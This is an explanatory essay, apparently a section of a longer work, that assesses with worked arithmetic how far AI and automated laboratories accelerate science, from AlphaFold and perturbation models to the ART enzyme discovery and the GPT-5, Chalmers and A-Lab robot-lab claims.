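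The test on planets would only be practice, because we already know that a short formula exists. Like the trial of experiment planners proposed earlier, the main test should use unexplained systems, such as enzymes or turbulent flows, and a separate laboratory. Each side would record its predictions in advance, with its confidence in each. If there were 20 new conditions, one side would have to be more accurate in at least 15 for luck to be an unlikely explanation.

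If the networks predicted as well as the formulas and flagged their own errors as reliably, scientists in that field could generalise without a law they can read. Finding a readable law would be worth the extra work if the formulas predicted better, or if only the formulas let scientists tell in advance where predictions would fail. The answer may well differ between enzymes and turbulence, so the test would have to be repeated in each field.

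## Whether data are running short, and what large datasets have given

Testing formulas against networks on enzymes or turbulence would take new measurements. Some researchers expect little from AI because they think such measurements are getting harder to obtain. The usual evidence is several economics studies that found each advance takes more research than it once did, but advances can take more research even while measurements get cheaper, as has happened in biology.

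### The rising cost of an advance

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, start from a simple equation:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

If growth stays steady while the number of researchers rises, research productivity must be falling. The density of transistors on computer chips doubled about every two years from the early 1970s, but by 2014 maintaining that pace took 18 times as many researchers. The 2017 version of the paper estimates that research productivity across the US economy has fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s. Over that time, research effort grew 23-fold and the economy's productivity growth slowed by a little less than half.

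These results depend on what counts as an idea. Bloom and colleagues define one as an improvement by a constant percentage, and acknowledge that a more accurate title might ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. Counting added transistors instead would lead to the opposite conclusion. Doubling every two years for 43 years multiplies density about three million times, so the last doubling added about 1.5 million times as many transistors to the same area as the first. With 18 times as many researchers, that is about 80,000 times as many transistors per researcher.

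*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) uses patent counts instead. It tracked US firms over 45 years and found that the average number of patents per unit of research spending had risen. Firms that patent more still grow faster, but a given increase in patents now brings less growth. The magazine Asterisk, describing a 2025 version of the study, reports that the average firm's ratio of patents to research spending rose by 50 percent after 1977, though the ratio varies too much to be sure that it rose at all. The number of "breakthrough" patents per dollar of research spending, meaning those whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones, tripled.

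Asterisk concludes that markets have become worse at turning inventions into growth. Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, because firms also file them to block rivals. But the study shows that slow growth alone can't prove a shortage of ideas. Neither group measured what scientists pay for data.

In drug research, the two kinds of cost have moved in opposite directions. According to Scannell, in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, fell about a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010. That is a halving every nine years. Scannell and colleagues named the trend Eroom's law in 2012, spelling "Moore" backwards, because computer chips had improved so quickly over the same period. DNA sequencing and several other laboratory methods had also become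 many times cheaper. A rough formula shows how this is possible:

cost per advance = cost per measurement × measurements per advance

A new drug can therefore cost more if it needs many more measurements, or if the cheap measurements reveal little about what happens in patients. Scannell thinks both have happened. When patents expire, good drugs become cheap, so a new drug for the same disease has to meet a higher standard. Companies then turn to diseases such as advanced Alzheimer's, for which animal and cell tests are poor guides to what works in people.

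Improving a test can help more than testing many more candidates. Suppose scores on a laboratory test have a correlation of 0.5 with how well drugs work in patients. The top scorer among 100 candidates would, on average, work 1.25 standard deviations better than a typical candidate. Testing 10,000 candidates would raise that to 1.93. A test with a correlation of 0.77 would give the same result with only 100 candidates.

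The decline in drug research stopped around 2010, and approvals per year have since roughly doubled. BioCentury's *2025 FDA approvals* (2026) counts 46 new molecular entities and 10 new biologics in 2025. Scannell attributes part of the improvement to genetics, which has helped companies find good tests for rare diseases with a simple genetic cause, but each drug for such a disease can help fewer patients.

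More recent evidence does not show a lasting recovery. *The pharmaceutical productivity gap* (2024), which analysed more than 80,000 clinical trials, estimates that researching a new drug costs over $3.5 billion and finds that too many drugs still fail in late trials. The consultancy Deloitte estimates that drug companies' expected return on research reached 7.0 percent in 2025. Excluding the new class of obesity and diabetes drugs, the estimate is 2.9 percent, down from 3.8 percent the year before.

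### Particle physics needs a new machine

Particle physics, Amodei's example of a field short of data, has an enormous amount of data, but most of it is the wrong kind. *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed* (Kohli, 2026) points out that the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva produces petabytes of data from trillions of collisions. But nearly all of these collisions repeat processes that physicists already understand, so they do little to help distinguish between theories that go beyond present knowledge.

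A collider can make heavy particles only if its beams have enough energy. For protons in a ring, the maximum energy of each beam is approximately

E = 0.3 × B × r

where E is in billions of electronvolts, B is the strength of the magnets in tesla, and r is the radius of the bends in metres. The LHC has magnets of 8.3 tesla and bends with a radius of 2,800 metres, which gives about 7,000 billion electronvolts. Going much higher takes stronger magnets or a longer tunnel, however clever the analysis.

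CERN, the laboratory that runs the LHC, published a feasibility study in 2025 for a collider ring about 91 kilometres around, compared with the LHC's 27. It estimated that the first stage would cost about 15 billion Swiss francs. This stage would precisely measure known particles such as the Higgs boson and could start in the late 2040s. A second machine in the same tunnel, with about six times the LHC's energy, would not start until the 2070s. Physicists don't know whether either machine would find a new particle.

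AI can help physicists make better use of the collisions they already have. Suppose 100 collisions that produced a new particle are mixed in with 10,000 ordinary ones. The number of ordinary collisions varies by chance with a standard deviation of √10,000, or 100, so the excess is only one standard deviation. If a program can keep half of the new collisions and discard 99 percent of the ordinary ones, 50 new ones remain among 100 ordinary ones, whose standard deviation is only 10. The excess is now five standard deviations, the usual standard for a discovery in physics. Without the program, physicists would need 25 times as many collisions to reach that standard.

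To write such a program, physicists normally have to know what the new particle would look like. Anomaly searches are designed to avoid this requirement. In one method, a neural network learns to compress and reconstruct ordinary collisions, and physicists examine the collisions it reconstructs badly. In another, a network looks for differences between collisions in a narrow range of energies and those just outside it. Teams at ATLAS and CMS, the LHC's two largest experiments, have tried these methods on real data, and the searches they had published by 2025 found no significant excess.

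Anomaly searches also have limits. A search in 1,000 independent places should find one or two excesses of three standard deviations by chance. The LHC's beams cross 40 million times a second, but each large experiment can store data from only a few thousand of those crossings. Software discards the rest within moments, so later analysis cannot recover an anomaly that the software missed.

A cheaper experiment can sometimes answer part of the question. In 2023 a group in Boulder, Colorado, used trapped molecules to test whether the electron's charge is very slightly lopsided, as many theories with heavy new particles predict. They found no lopsidedness, which counts against some particles too heavy for the LHC to make. A positive result would have shown that something new exists without showing which particle was responsible. Experiments like this support Yudkowsky and Soares's advice to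 look for faster tests, though this one took physicists years to build.

### Genomes became cheap

Measurements are no longer scarce in DNA sequencing. According to the US National Human Genome Research Institute, sequencing a human genome cost about $95 million in 2001 and about $500 in 2022. The price fell by a factor of roughly 180,000, halving about every 14 months on average.

Even a complete genome doesn't show what most of its genes do, or whether the person will fall ill. To connect DNA to disease, researchers also need health records from the people whose DNA they sequence. UK Biobank recruited half a million volunteers aged 40 to 69 between 2006 and 2010, and had sequenced nearly all of their genomes by 2023. Cheaper methods shortened the sequencing, but researchers still have to wait years for enough volunteers to develop a disease such as Parkinson's.

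Cheap sequencing has been more useful where one sequence can help to interpret another. The best example is the prediction of protein shapes.

### The two kinds of data behind AlphaFold

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Finding one protein's shape in a laboratory can take years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to Kohli, who leads Google DeepMind's scientific work. Even at $100,000 each, replacing the 230,000 structures in the Protein Data Bank would cost $23 billion, more than the first stage of CERN's proposed collider.

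In 2020, AlphaFold 2 learned from about 170,000 of these structures, all in a common format. Its predecessor had won the CASP contest in 2018, but Kohli writes that it was not accurate enough to be useful. AlphaFold 2 predicted the structures of most of the contest's proteins to within about the width of an atom.

The program's second source of data was evolution. Suppose a positively charged amino acid at position 20 of a protein attracts a negatively charged one at position 85, and this attraction holds the chain together. If a mutation makes position 20 negative, the protein may fall apart unless position 85 becomes positive. In thousands of related proteins from different species, the two positions therefore tend to change together. A program that detects this pattern can infer that they touch, even though they are far apart along the chain.

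Cheap sequencing gave AlphaFold an enormous supply of protein sequences, which biologists had collected for other reasons. The developers found that its accuracy dropped sharply when a protein had fewer than about 30 known relatives, but that having more than about 100 made little difference. They also used an early version to predict shapes for about 350,000 sequences with no known structure, and added these predictions to the training data. Better analysis did replace laboratory work here, but the program had learned how sequences correspond to shapes from decades of laboratory results.

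AlphaFold's public database now has predictions for more than 200 million proteins. AlphaFold works best on natural proteins that settle into one stable shape and have many relatives, and is less reliable for proteins that switch between two shapes. In 2024, Devlina Chakravarty, Lauren Porter and colleagues tested versions of AlphaFold on such proteins. They generated about 280,000 predictions for proteins that were probably in the training data, and found both shapes for 35 percent of those proteins. With a similar number of attempts, they found both shapes for only one in seven proteins outside the training data.

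Matthew Masters, Amr Mahmoud and Markus Lill replaced the amino acids around the binding site of a protein that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells, with glycine, the smallest amino acid. This removed most of what holds ATP in place. AlphaFold 3, a later version that also predicts how proteins bind to other molecules, still put ATP in the same position, as did three similar programs. The programs' training data included many proteins of this type with ATP attached, and their predictions seem to have depended more on resemblance to those proteins than on the forces between atoms.

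These tests show that AlphaFold has learned a regularity that holds for proteins like those in its training data, and can fail when someone intervenes. It is still just as useful for ordinary proteins. Kohli himself lists protein motion and function as open problems.

### Predicting how cells respond to genetic changes

Biologists mainly want a model of a cell to predict what will happen if they change a gene or give a drug. They can now use CRISPR to switch a gene on or off in thousands of cells and measure the activity of most of the other genes in each cell. Several groups have trained large neural networks on such data, often after training them on data from tens of millions of undisturbed cells.

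In August 2025, Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders compared seven of these networks against very simple methods. One test used an experiment in which biologists had increased the activity of 100 genes one at a time and of 124 pairs of genes. The networks trained on the results for all the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the results for the other half.

The simple method added the effects of the two genes on a logarithmic scale. If turning up gene A doubles the activity of gene X, and turning up gene B triples it, the method predicts that turning up both will multiply it by six. By definition, this method can't predict interactions between genes, yet all the networks had larger errors. The networks were also no better at finding interactions than a method that predicted no change.

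For single genes they had not seen, the networks did about as well as predicting the average response to all the other changes. A simple linear model did better when it used data on genetic changes in another type of cell, but data from undisturbed cells helped it very little. This gives some support to Duraisamy's argument that passive records are a poor basis for predicting interventions, though it doesn't show that a better network would fail too.

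Other researchers blame the scoring method. Suppose switching off a gene changes the activity of 20 out of 1,000 genes by one unit each, and measurement noise has a standard deviation of 0.2. The table compares three predictions by their total squared error.

| Prediction | Error from the 20 genes that respond | Error from the other 980 | Error from noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gene changes | 20 | 0 | 40 | 60 |
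| All 20 changes correct, small errors of 0.15 elsewhere | 0 | 22 | 40 | 62 |
| Everything correct | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 |

The second prediction identifies every gene that responds, which is what a biologist wants to know, but it scores slightly worse than predicting that nothing happens. Henry Miller and colleagues made a similar argument in October 2025. They checked which scoring methods could distinguish a good prediction from an uninformative one, and reported that deep networks beat uninformative baselines on the methods that could. This result addresses part of the criticism, but beating an average response is a low standard. To be useful, a network also has to predict interactions that adding two effects would miss.

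Networks may need more data, and datasets have grown quickly. Tahoe-100M, released in 2025, covers 100 million cancer cells of 50 types under about 1,100 drug treatments. In June 2025 the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, introduced State, a network trained on more than 100 million treated cells. Its developers reported that it predicted responses better than simple baselines. State mainly predicts how a familiar treatment will affect a different type of cell, which is easier than predicting the effect of a treatment nobody has tried.

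These datasets are smaller than their cell counts suggest. Tahoe-100M has about 1,800 cells for each of 55,000 combinations of cell type and treatment. Measuring more cells in a combination reduces the noise but adds no information about new drugs. The treatments include fewer than 400 drugs, most of them at three doses, so a network learning how drugs in general affect cells has fewer than 400 examples. By comparison, the Protein Data Bank had about 170,000 structures when AlphaFold 2 was trained on it.

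Nobody can measure every combination of genes. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which form about 200 million pairs. Testing every pair in one type of cell, with 100 cells per pair, would take 20 billion cells. Robots can collect such data faster, but biologists will still need models that generalise from a small share of the possible experiments.

### An enzyme system in public databases

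Existing data can also contain discoveries that nobody has noticed. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues write in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that databases of DNA from the environment double every four years, and that the experts who examine unusual sequences by eye cannot keep up. Standard software finds only the features it was programmed to detect.

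Yoon and colleagues at Anthropic used agents running on Claude, the company's AI model, to search public databases for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Anthropic announced the results on 23 September 2026 in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*. According to Infobae's *Una IA encontró algo nuevo dentro de un virus* (2026), 949 sessions ran for 21.5 hours without human intervention.

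The agents collected more than 200,000 possible enzymes and narrowed them to about 3,500 candidate systems, then to about 20, according to Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus*. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that the same search would take an expert weeks or months.

One agent reading the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria found a row of repeats, each about 200 letters long, beside the gene for a reverse transcriptase and a second gene of unknown function. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, and Anthropic named it ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptase. One virus that carries it had been in the literature since 2021, but the biologists who published its genome identified only the enzyme and did not describe the repeats or the second gene.

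The system's function is still unknown. Yoon and colleagues reanalysed data from a 2022 experiment on infected bacteria and found that the repeats produce many small RNA molecules, which they confirmed by putting the repeats into *E. coli*. But they have not shown that the enzyme works, or that it uses these RNA molecules. Feng Zhang, one of the biologists behind CRISPR gene editing, called the repeats "genuinely intriguing". Other scientists have not yet reviewed the results.

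A few days after the announcement, a group in Copenhagen said it had been studying the same system for four years. Zimmer, in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, reports that the computational biologist Mario Rodríguez Mestre came across the enzymes in 2022 and is a co-inventor on a 2023 patent filing that includes them. He and his colleagues say they recognised the repeats more than a year ago, partly from the same 2022 experiment that Yoon and colleagues used, but had not published the finding.

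The Copenhagen group had also used Claude regularly for about three of those four years and given it drafts of a manuscript and Mestre's dissertation. Mestre worries that Anthropic trained later models on this material, though he says he can't be sure. Anthropic replied that it did not train Claude on any user transcripts, that its biologists cannot see them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the University of California, San Francisco, told Zimmer that many people in the field already knew about these systems.

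Anthropic's own tests make it plausible that Claude could have found the repeats without a leak. According to Infobae, Yoon and colleagues put the DNA sequence in the prompts of seven of Anthropic's models, and the four most capable noticed the repeats in at least 90 percent of attempts. When the models instead had the same data in files, along with analysis tools, one model's rate fell to 32 percent, often because it never read a long enough stretch of DNA. These tests don't settle the dispute, because noticing repeats in a given sequence is easier than choosing that sequence from thousands of candidates.

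An outside group could test this more directly by inserting invented repeat systems, which no user could have described to Claude, into a large collection of artificial genomes and running the same agents on it. The group could also include genomes without such systems to see how often the agents report one that isn't there.

Whoever deserves the credit, the evidence was in public data for years, and both people and AI found it there. The Copenhagen group's work suggests that Claude saved experts weeks or months of searching rather than finding something they could not have found. Learning what the enzyme does will take laboratory experiments, as it did with CRISPR.

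### What can stand in for missing data

Simulation can replace measurements when scientists know the underlying laws but have difficulty calculating their consequences. Kohli's example is GNoME, a Google DeepMind system that searches for stable crystals. The laws of quantum chemistry determine which arrangements of atoms are stable, but the calculations take a lot of computing time. GNoME learned to approximate them, proposed 2.2 million new crystals, and predicted that 380,000 of these would be stable.

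Kohli's team estimated that this was equivalent to 800 years of progress. They counted predicted crystals, not useful materials, and Kohli accepts that chemists must still make and test the promising ones. Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined a sample in 2024 and found little evidence that the proposals were both new and useful. A simulator also can't reveal a law its programmers left out, so physicists could simulate a trillion more collisions using known particles without learning whether an unknown one exists.

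Before collecting new data, researchers can often check whether better analysis of existing data could be enough. They simulate the existing data under each rival explanation, add realistic noise, and see whether any method can tell the results apart. If none can, they need a different measurement. The data on the unexplained turning of Mercury's orbit would have passed this check, while the three frames of a falling apple would have failed.

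Drug companies could test their laboratory models against results they already have. They could take a few hundred drugs that have succeeded or failed in patients and measure how well an animal test, a cell culture or an AI model ranks them. The results must not be in the AI's training data, so the fairest cases would be trials that finish after the model is trained. Scannell argues that companies have too little incentive to develop better tests, because competitors can use the findings without paying for them. Public funding might therefore help more than a better algorithm.

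It is not yet known whether cell models will improve with more data. Biologists could find out by training the same network on 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 genetic changes and testing it each time on the same set of unfamiliar ones. Repeating the measurements would show how much of the error comes from noise and is therefore unavoidable. If the avoidable error fell by 10 percent with each doubling of the data, halving it would take almost 100 times as many changes. Starting from 2,000, that would be nearly 200,000, about ten times the number of human genes, so biologists would have to include pairs of genes or many types of cell. If the error stopped falling well above the noise level, they would probably do better to measure something else, such as the proteins in each cell.

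## How much faster automated laboratories produce evidence

Measuring the effects of 200,000 genetic changes would take an enormous amount of laboratory work. Robots can do much of it day and night, and in a closed-loop system an algorithm also chooses which experiment they run next.

Claims about how much time automated laboratories save often mix three quantities, even though a laboratory can improve one of them a hundredfold without changing the others. Throughput is the number of experiments a laboratory completes in a day. Speed is how soon a result is available for the next experiment to build on. The information per experiment depends on how well the experiment was chosen and how reliable the measurement is.

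### The first robot scientists

In 2004, the computer scientist Ross King and his colleagues described a robot that worked out what genes do in yeast. Biologists often know that yeast makes a certain enzyme but not which gene codes for it. The robot grew yeast strains that each lacked one gene and checked which nutrients they needed to survive.

*A review of active learning approaches to experimental design* explains how the software took the price of each experiment into account. It chose the experiment with the lowest expected cost of reaching the right answer:

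expected cost = price of this experiment + P(yes) × expected cost after a yes + P(no) × expected cost after a no

Suppose any of eight genes could be the right one, a test of one gene costs $10, and a test of any group of genes costs $15. Testing genes one at a time costs $43.75 on average, and repeatedly halving the list with group tests costs $45. The best plan is to use one group test to cut the list to four genes and then test those one at a time, which costs $37.50 on average.

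King's team reported that choosing experiments this way cost about a third as much as always choosing the cheapest one, and about a hundredth as much as choosing at random. The software did about as well as people who planned experiments for the same problem, so the hundredfold saving is only over random choice.

King's next robot, Adam, began operating at the end of 2005. According to *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery*, it used a logical model of yeast's metabolism and looked for similar genes in other species to suggest which genes might encode enzymes that had no known gene. In 2009 the team reported that Adam had identified several of these genes, and confirmed its conclusions with manual experiments.

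*Representation of research hypotheses* reports that Adam could start about 1,000 experiments and make over 200,000 observations a day. Most of those observations were repeated readings of the same growing cultures, and a series of readings might answer only one question, such as whether a strain grows more slowly than normal. Each experiment ran for up to five days. Adam could start about 365,000 experiments a year, but if each experiment depended on the result of the last and took the full five days, it could complete only 73 in sequence.

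### A successor in Sweden

King now works with a group at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg that has connected language models to a yeast laboratory. Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge*, describe how their system goes from a hypothesis to a revised one:

1. Software searches about 60,000 recorded facts about yeast and finds 735 patterns, such as a group of strains that all tolerate lithium badly.
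2. A statistical model links these patterns to the levels of amino acids in 4,678 strains, each missing one gene. This produces 1,933 hypotheses. For example, strains that tolerate lithium badly tend to contain little arginine, so extra arginine might protect yeast from lithium.
3. A language model designs an experiment to test the hypothesis, and the system translates the design into instructions for the machines.
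4. Robots mix the ingredients, grow the yeast and take samples. A mass spectrometer measures the chemicals inside the cells.
5. Software analyses the results and stores them in a database, whether or not they support the hypothesis.

People prepared the stock solutions, moved some plates between machines and carried files between computers that had no network connection. They also reviewed the experiments for safety and decided what kinds of question the system could investigate. In *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments*, King told The Brighter Side of News that people are still essential for setting priorities and interpreting what the results mean for science more broadly.

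The group tested eight of the 1,933 hypotheses and a ninth that the system formed later from its own results. Each hypothesis predicted that feeding yeast a compound would raise the compound's level inside the cells, and that the higher level would change the yeast's resistance to some stress. Both predictions held for only one hypothesis, which concerned arginine and caffeine. Caffeine cut growth by about 53 percent, and each added millimole of arginine per litre cut it by a further 19 percent beyond their separate effects.

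In six of the nine cases, the added compound significantly changed the yeast's resistance, but only three of those changes went in the predicted direction, as would be expected from guessing. Six cases are too few to show that the hypotheses were worthless, but they provide no evidence that the system did better than chance. Amino acids chosen only as controls often changed the yeast's resistance too, so a biologist picking compounds at random might also have found new effects.

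Glutamate had not affected resistance to formic acid in the way the system predicted, so software searched the chemical measurements from that experiment for a better explanation. It suggested aminoadipate, and in the next experiment this compound partly protected yeast from the acid. Brunnsåker and colleagues caution that aminoadipate and formic acid are both highly toxic, which can make such a result misleading. If each alone cut growth to 10 percent of normal and their effects were independent, the two together would cut it to 1 percent. Growth of 2 percent would then count as protection, even though the yeast would hardly be growing.

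The database also made one experiment unnecessary. When the system proposed that proline makes yeast less resistant to formic acid, it found that proline had already served as a control in the aminoadipate experiment, and those data did not support the idea.

### GPT-5 and a robotic laboratory in Boston

The largest recent experiment with a language model in charge of design took place at Ginkgo Bioworks, a Boston company with a robotic laboratory that customers can use over the internet. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, reports how OpenAI's GPT-5 was used to look for a cheaper way to make proteins without living cells. The method mixes DNA for the desired protein with the contents of broken-open *E. coli* cells, called lysate, and adds sugars, salts and other chemicals. The test protein glows green, so a machine can measure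 how much of it the mixture has made.

GPT-5 designed plates of 78 different mixtures, with four copies of each mixture. A program checked that the robots could make them, then the robots mixed and incubated them, and the measurements went back to GPT-5. People changed other things during the experiments.

| Round | Mixtures tested | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7,502 | Staff improved the stock solutions after early measurements varied too much |
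| 1 | 1,656 | GPT-5 received the results of round 0 |
| 2 | 3,586 | Staff bought some of the extra chemicals GPT-5 had suggested |
| 3 | 3,211 | Staff introduced new DNA and better lysate; GPT-5 received internet access, analysis software, more detailed data and a paper describing the best recipe so far |
| 4 | 4,244 | No major change |
| 5 | 7,809 | Experts wrote criteria for scoring GPT-5's reasoning |

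These rounds add up to about 28,000 mixtures on 480 plates. The better-known totals, 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates, come from the paper's discussion and OpenAI's announcement.

The project took six months, although the last three of its six rounds took only two months. According to Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*, GPT-5 needed about an hour per round to analyse the data and design new experiments. The mixtures usually incubated for 20 hours. Analysis, design and incubation for all six rounds therefore come to a little over five days, about 3 percent of the six months. Much of the rest probably went on running hundreds of plates in batches, obtaining chemicals and improving the procedure.

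If GPT-5 had planned each round instantly, the project would have finished about six hours sooner. GPT-5 had a larger but still limited advantage over slower planners. If people had needed a week to design each round, the project would have taken about 32 weeks instead of 26, assuming their designs were equally good.

### Where the 40 percent saving came from

The best recipe made protein for $422 a gram, 40 percent less than the previous best of $698, published by Olsen and colleagues in 2025. It was cheaper because the mixture cost about $1,283 a litre instead of $1,676, and each litre yielded 27 percent more protein.

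Roughly five sixths of the fall in cost per litre came from using less lysate and DNA, by far the most expensive ingredients. The new recipe has 25 percent lysate instead of 30, and a little over half as much DNA. Ginkgo's standard procedure fixed both amounts, so it seems the staff chose them, not GPT-5. With the old amounts of lysate and DNA and the same yield, protein would have cost about $530 a gram, a saving of 24 percent.

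It is also hard to tell what raised the yield. Performance jumped in round 3, when GPT-5 was given new tools and the earlier recipe, and the staff improved the DNA and lysate. Smith and colleagues credit all of these changes together, and their data can't separate the effects. They also took the earlier recipe's yield from Olsen and colleagues' paper, so the comparison includes any difference between the two laboratories. Repeating the earlier recipe with Ginkgo's lysate and DNA would have removed this problem.

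GPT-5 did contribute some useful chemistry. Before it saw the earlier recipe, it suggested several of the cheap ingredients used in that recipe, including ribose and simpler building blocks for RNA. The price of all the ingredients except lysate and DNA fell from $60 to $26 per gram of protein. Only two of its 480 plates had serious design errors. In one, it specified more chemicals than the wells were meant to hold.

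The robots made it possible to test so many mixtures, but the $422 result came from small tubes that people filled by hand. In the robots' plates, where less oxygen reaches the mixture, the same recipe made a tenth as much protein. Another of GPT-5's recipes, better suited to plates, made nearly three times as much protein there as the old recipe, although its measurements varied widely.

Testing thousands of mixtures also means that some will score well by chance. Copies of the same mixture typically varied by 17 percent, so the average of four copies has an error of about 8.5 percent. Even if all 7,809 mixtures in round 5 had been equally good, the highest scorer would have looked about 32 percent better than average, so the team was right to retest the most promising ones.

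Smith and colleagues did not give another planner the same robots and budget, so their project doesn't show how many experiments the language model saved. Researchers have used machine learning to improve these mixtures since at least 2011, and an ordinary optimisation program might have found an equally good recipe with fewer plates. The project does show that a language model can run a long search competently.

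It also produced less general knowledge than the number of experiments suggests. The team tried one of the best recipes on 12 other proteins, and only six reached a level visible in a standard test. OpenAI acknowledges in *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) that the results cover one protein and one type of mixture.

GPT-5 did propose some broader rules. For instance, it found that in round 5, mixtures with spermidine, a cheap additive, made about twice as much protein as those without. But GPT-5 had selected which mixtures contained spermidine, and may have added it mainly to recipes that were already good. Mixtures with adenosine showed almost the same advantage, and at least one of the best recipes contained both. The robots could test spermidine's effect by making a few hundred varied mixtures, each with and without it, changing nothing else. Smith and colleagues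 say that GPT-5's explanations still need such tests.

### The A-Lab and its new materials

An automated laboratory's analysis of its results can also be wrong. The A-Lab in Berkeley, California, makes inorganic materials by mixing powders and heating them in furnaces. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) originally reported that the A-Lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted in 17 days.

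In March 2024, Leeman, Liu and colleagues argued in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* that two thirds of the materials were probably already known. The disagreement was about how the atoms were arranged. For example, a computer might predict a crystal in which iron and chromium atoms occupy separate, regular positions, when chemists have already made one with the same ingredients in which the two metals share those positions at random. The prediction would appear new when checked against a database that lists only ordered crystals.

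The A-Lab identified its products by X-ray diffraction, which measures how a crystal scatters X-rays. The ordered and disordered versions of a compound can give very similar patterns, so software searching for the ordered version may mistake a disordered product for it.

In January 2026, Szymanski and colleagues published an *Author Correction*. After checking the patterns by hand, they confirmed 36 successes, called four inconclusive and removed one compound that the A-Lab's training data had included by mistake. They also said that "new" had meant new to the A-Lab's software, not necessarily to science. The corrected paper counts a disordered version of a target as a success. The correction supports the claim that the robots can make most of the materials they attempt, but it doesn't answer Leeman and colleagues' objection that many of these materials were already known. Reviews such as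 *Artificial Intelligence Empowered New Materials* and *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery* give the original figure of 41.

The closed loop contributed less than the robots and the existing literature. Of the 36 successes, 30 came from recipes proposed by software trained on published experiments. An algorithm that used the A-Lab's own results found recipes for the other six and improved the yield of three more.

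That algorithm did collect knowledge that applies to more than one material. Powders usually react two at a time, so if two ingredients always form the same intermediate, the laboratory can predict part of what happens in any recipe that contains both. The A-Lab recorded 88 such reactions, which in some cases let it rule out up to 80 percent of the remaining recipes for a target without testing them.

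The A-Lab's failures were also informative. Eleven of the 17 materials it could not make involved slow reactions, and people made two of these by regrinding the powders and heating them to higher temperatures. Every attempt to make one compound of lanthanum, manganese and oxygen instead produced another compound of those elements, which the database wrongly listed as highly unstable. This exposed an error in the calculations behind the predictions.

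The A-Lab now also tests battery materials. According to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*, when a rack jams at night, the system alerts a graduate student, who tries to fix it from home. A new furnace will record reactions as they happen, which should help the team predict how to make other materials.

### Which speed-ups have a fair comparison

Scientific American also reports that the A-Lab works at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher, but doesn't say how anyone measured this. In 2023 the A-Lab tested 353 recipes in 17 days, or about 21 a day. At a hundredth of that pace, a chemist would finish one recipe about every five days. But a chemist with four furnaces, as the A-Lab had, could prepare several samples in a day and heat them together, so the A-Lab's advantage would probably be much smaller than 100-fold. The A-Lab may have become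 faster since 2023, but a fair comparison would still give the chemist the same furnaces.

Other claims have similar gaps.

| Claim | Compared with | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| King's team: experiments cost a third or a hundredth as much | Always choosing the cheapest; choosing at random | Little, since people planned experiments for the same problem and did about as well |
| GPT-5 and Ginkgo: protein 40 percent cheaper | A recipe from another laboratory | Other planners with the same robots |
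| A-Lab: about 100 times human speed | An unspecified researcher | The task, the equipment and the measurements |
| Lila Sciences: a cell therapy for about 1 percent of the usual cost | The leading development effort | Independent confirmation |
| Roche: a cancer drug candidate 25 percent faster | Conventional methods | A matched project without AI |
| Recursion: up to 2.2 million experiments a week | Nothing | Any measure of what the experiments reveal |

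The only claim with a good human comparison is about planning, and that comparison showed no clear advantage for the software. A machine that works at night and fills hundreds of wells at once still has a higher throughput than a person with a pipette, but the size of the gain is uncertain because published comparisons rarely test people and machines on the same task with the same equipment.

Faster answers may also change which questions scientists ask. Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, told Scientific American that people lose interest when they wait three months for a result, and ask different questions when it comes quickly. If he is right, the number of experiments doesn't measure the full benefit. Andrew Beam of Lila Sciences argues in the same article that most Nobel-worthy discoveries are limited by intelligence, not throughput. His company sells AI for scientific reasoning, but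 the results from Chalmers fit his view, since the robots there tested hypotheses that were often wrong.

### Results that made a model more general

Most of these laboratories look for the best version of something already defined, such as a cheaper mixture or a purer powder. The clearest exceptions come from research on yeast. When yeast runs out of sugar, it starts consuming the alcohol it has made, which biologists call the diauxic shift. In 2019, King and his colleagues used software and robots to improve a model of this shift over three cycles. According to *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026), the work added 92 genes and 1,048 interactions to the model, increases of 45 and 147 percent.

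King's team reported that experiments designed to test particular hypotheses improved the model more than a larger set of high-throughput measurements did. This is direct evidence that the information per experiment can matter more than the number of experiments. A stronger test would be whether the model predicts the effects of removing genes that weren't used to build it, because a bigger model isn't necessarily more general.

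More recently, Bjurström, Gower and colleagues proposed in *Investigating uncharacterised genes in Saccharomyces cerevisiae using robot scientists* that a yeast gene of previously unknown function controls genes for consuming alcohol and for respiration while the yeast still has sugar. Biologists can test this mechanistic claim by changing the gene and measuring the activity of the genes it is supposed to control.

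King's group is also building Genesis, a system meant to control 1,000 tiny bioreactors and complete 1,000 cycles of hypothesis and experiment a day. If each experiment takes a day, the cycles would have to run in parallel, with each of 1,000 separate inquiries advancing by one step a day. Such a system would be more useful for modelling a cell, which has many parts that scientists can study separately, than for a problem in which each answer determines the next question.

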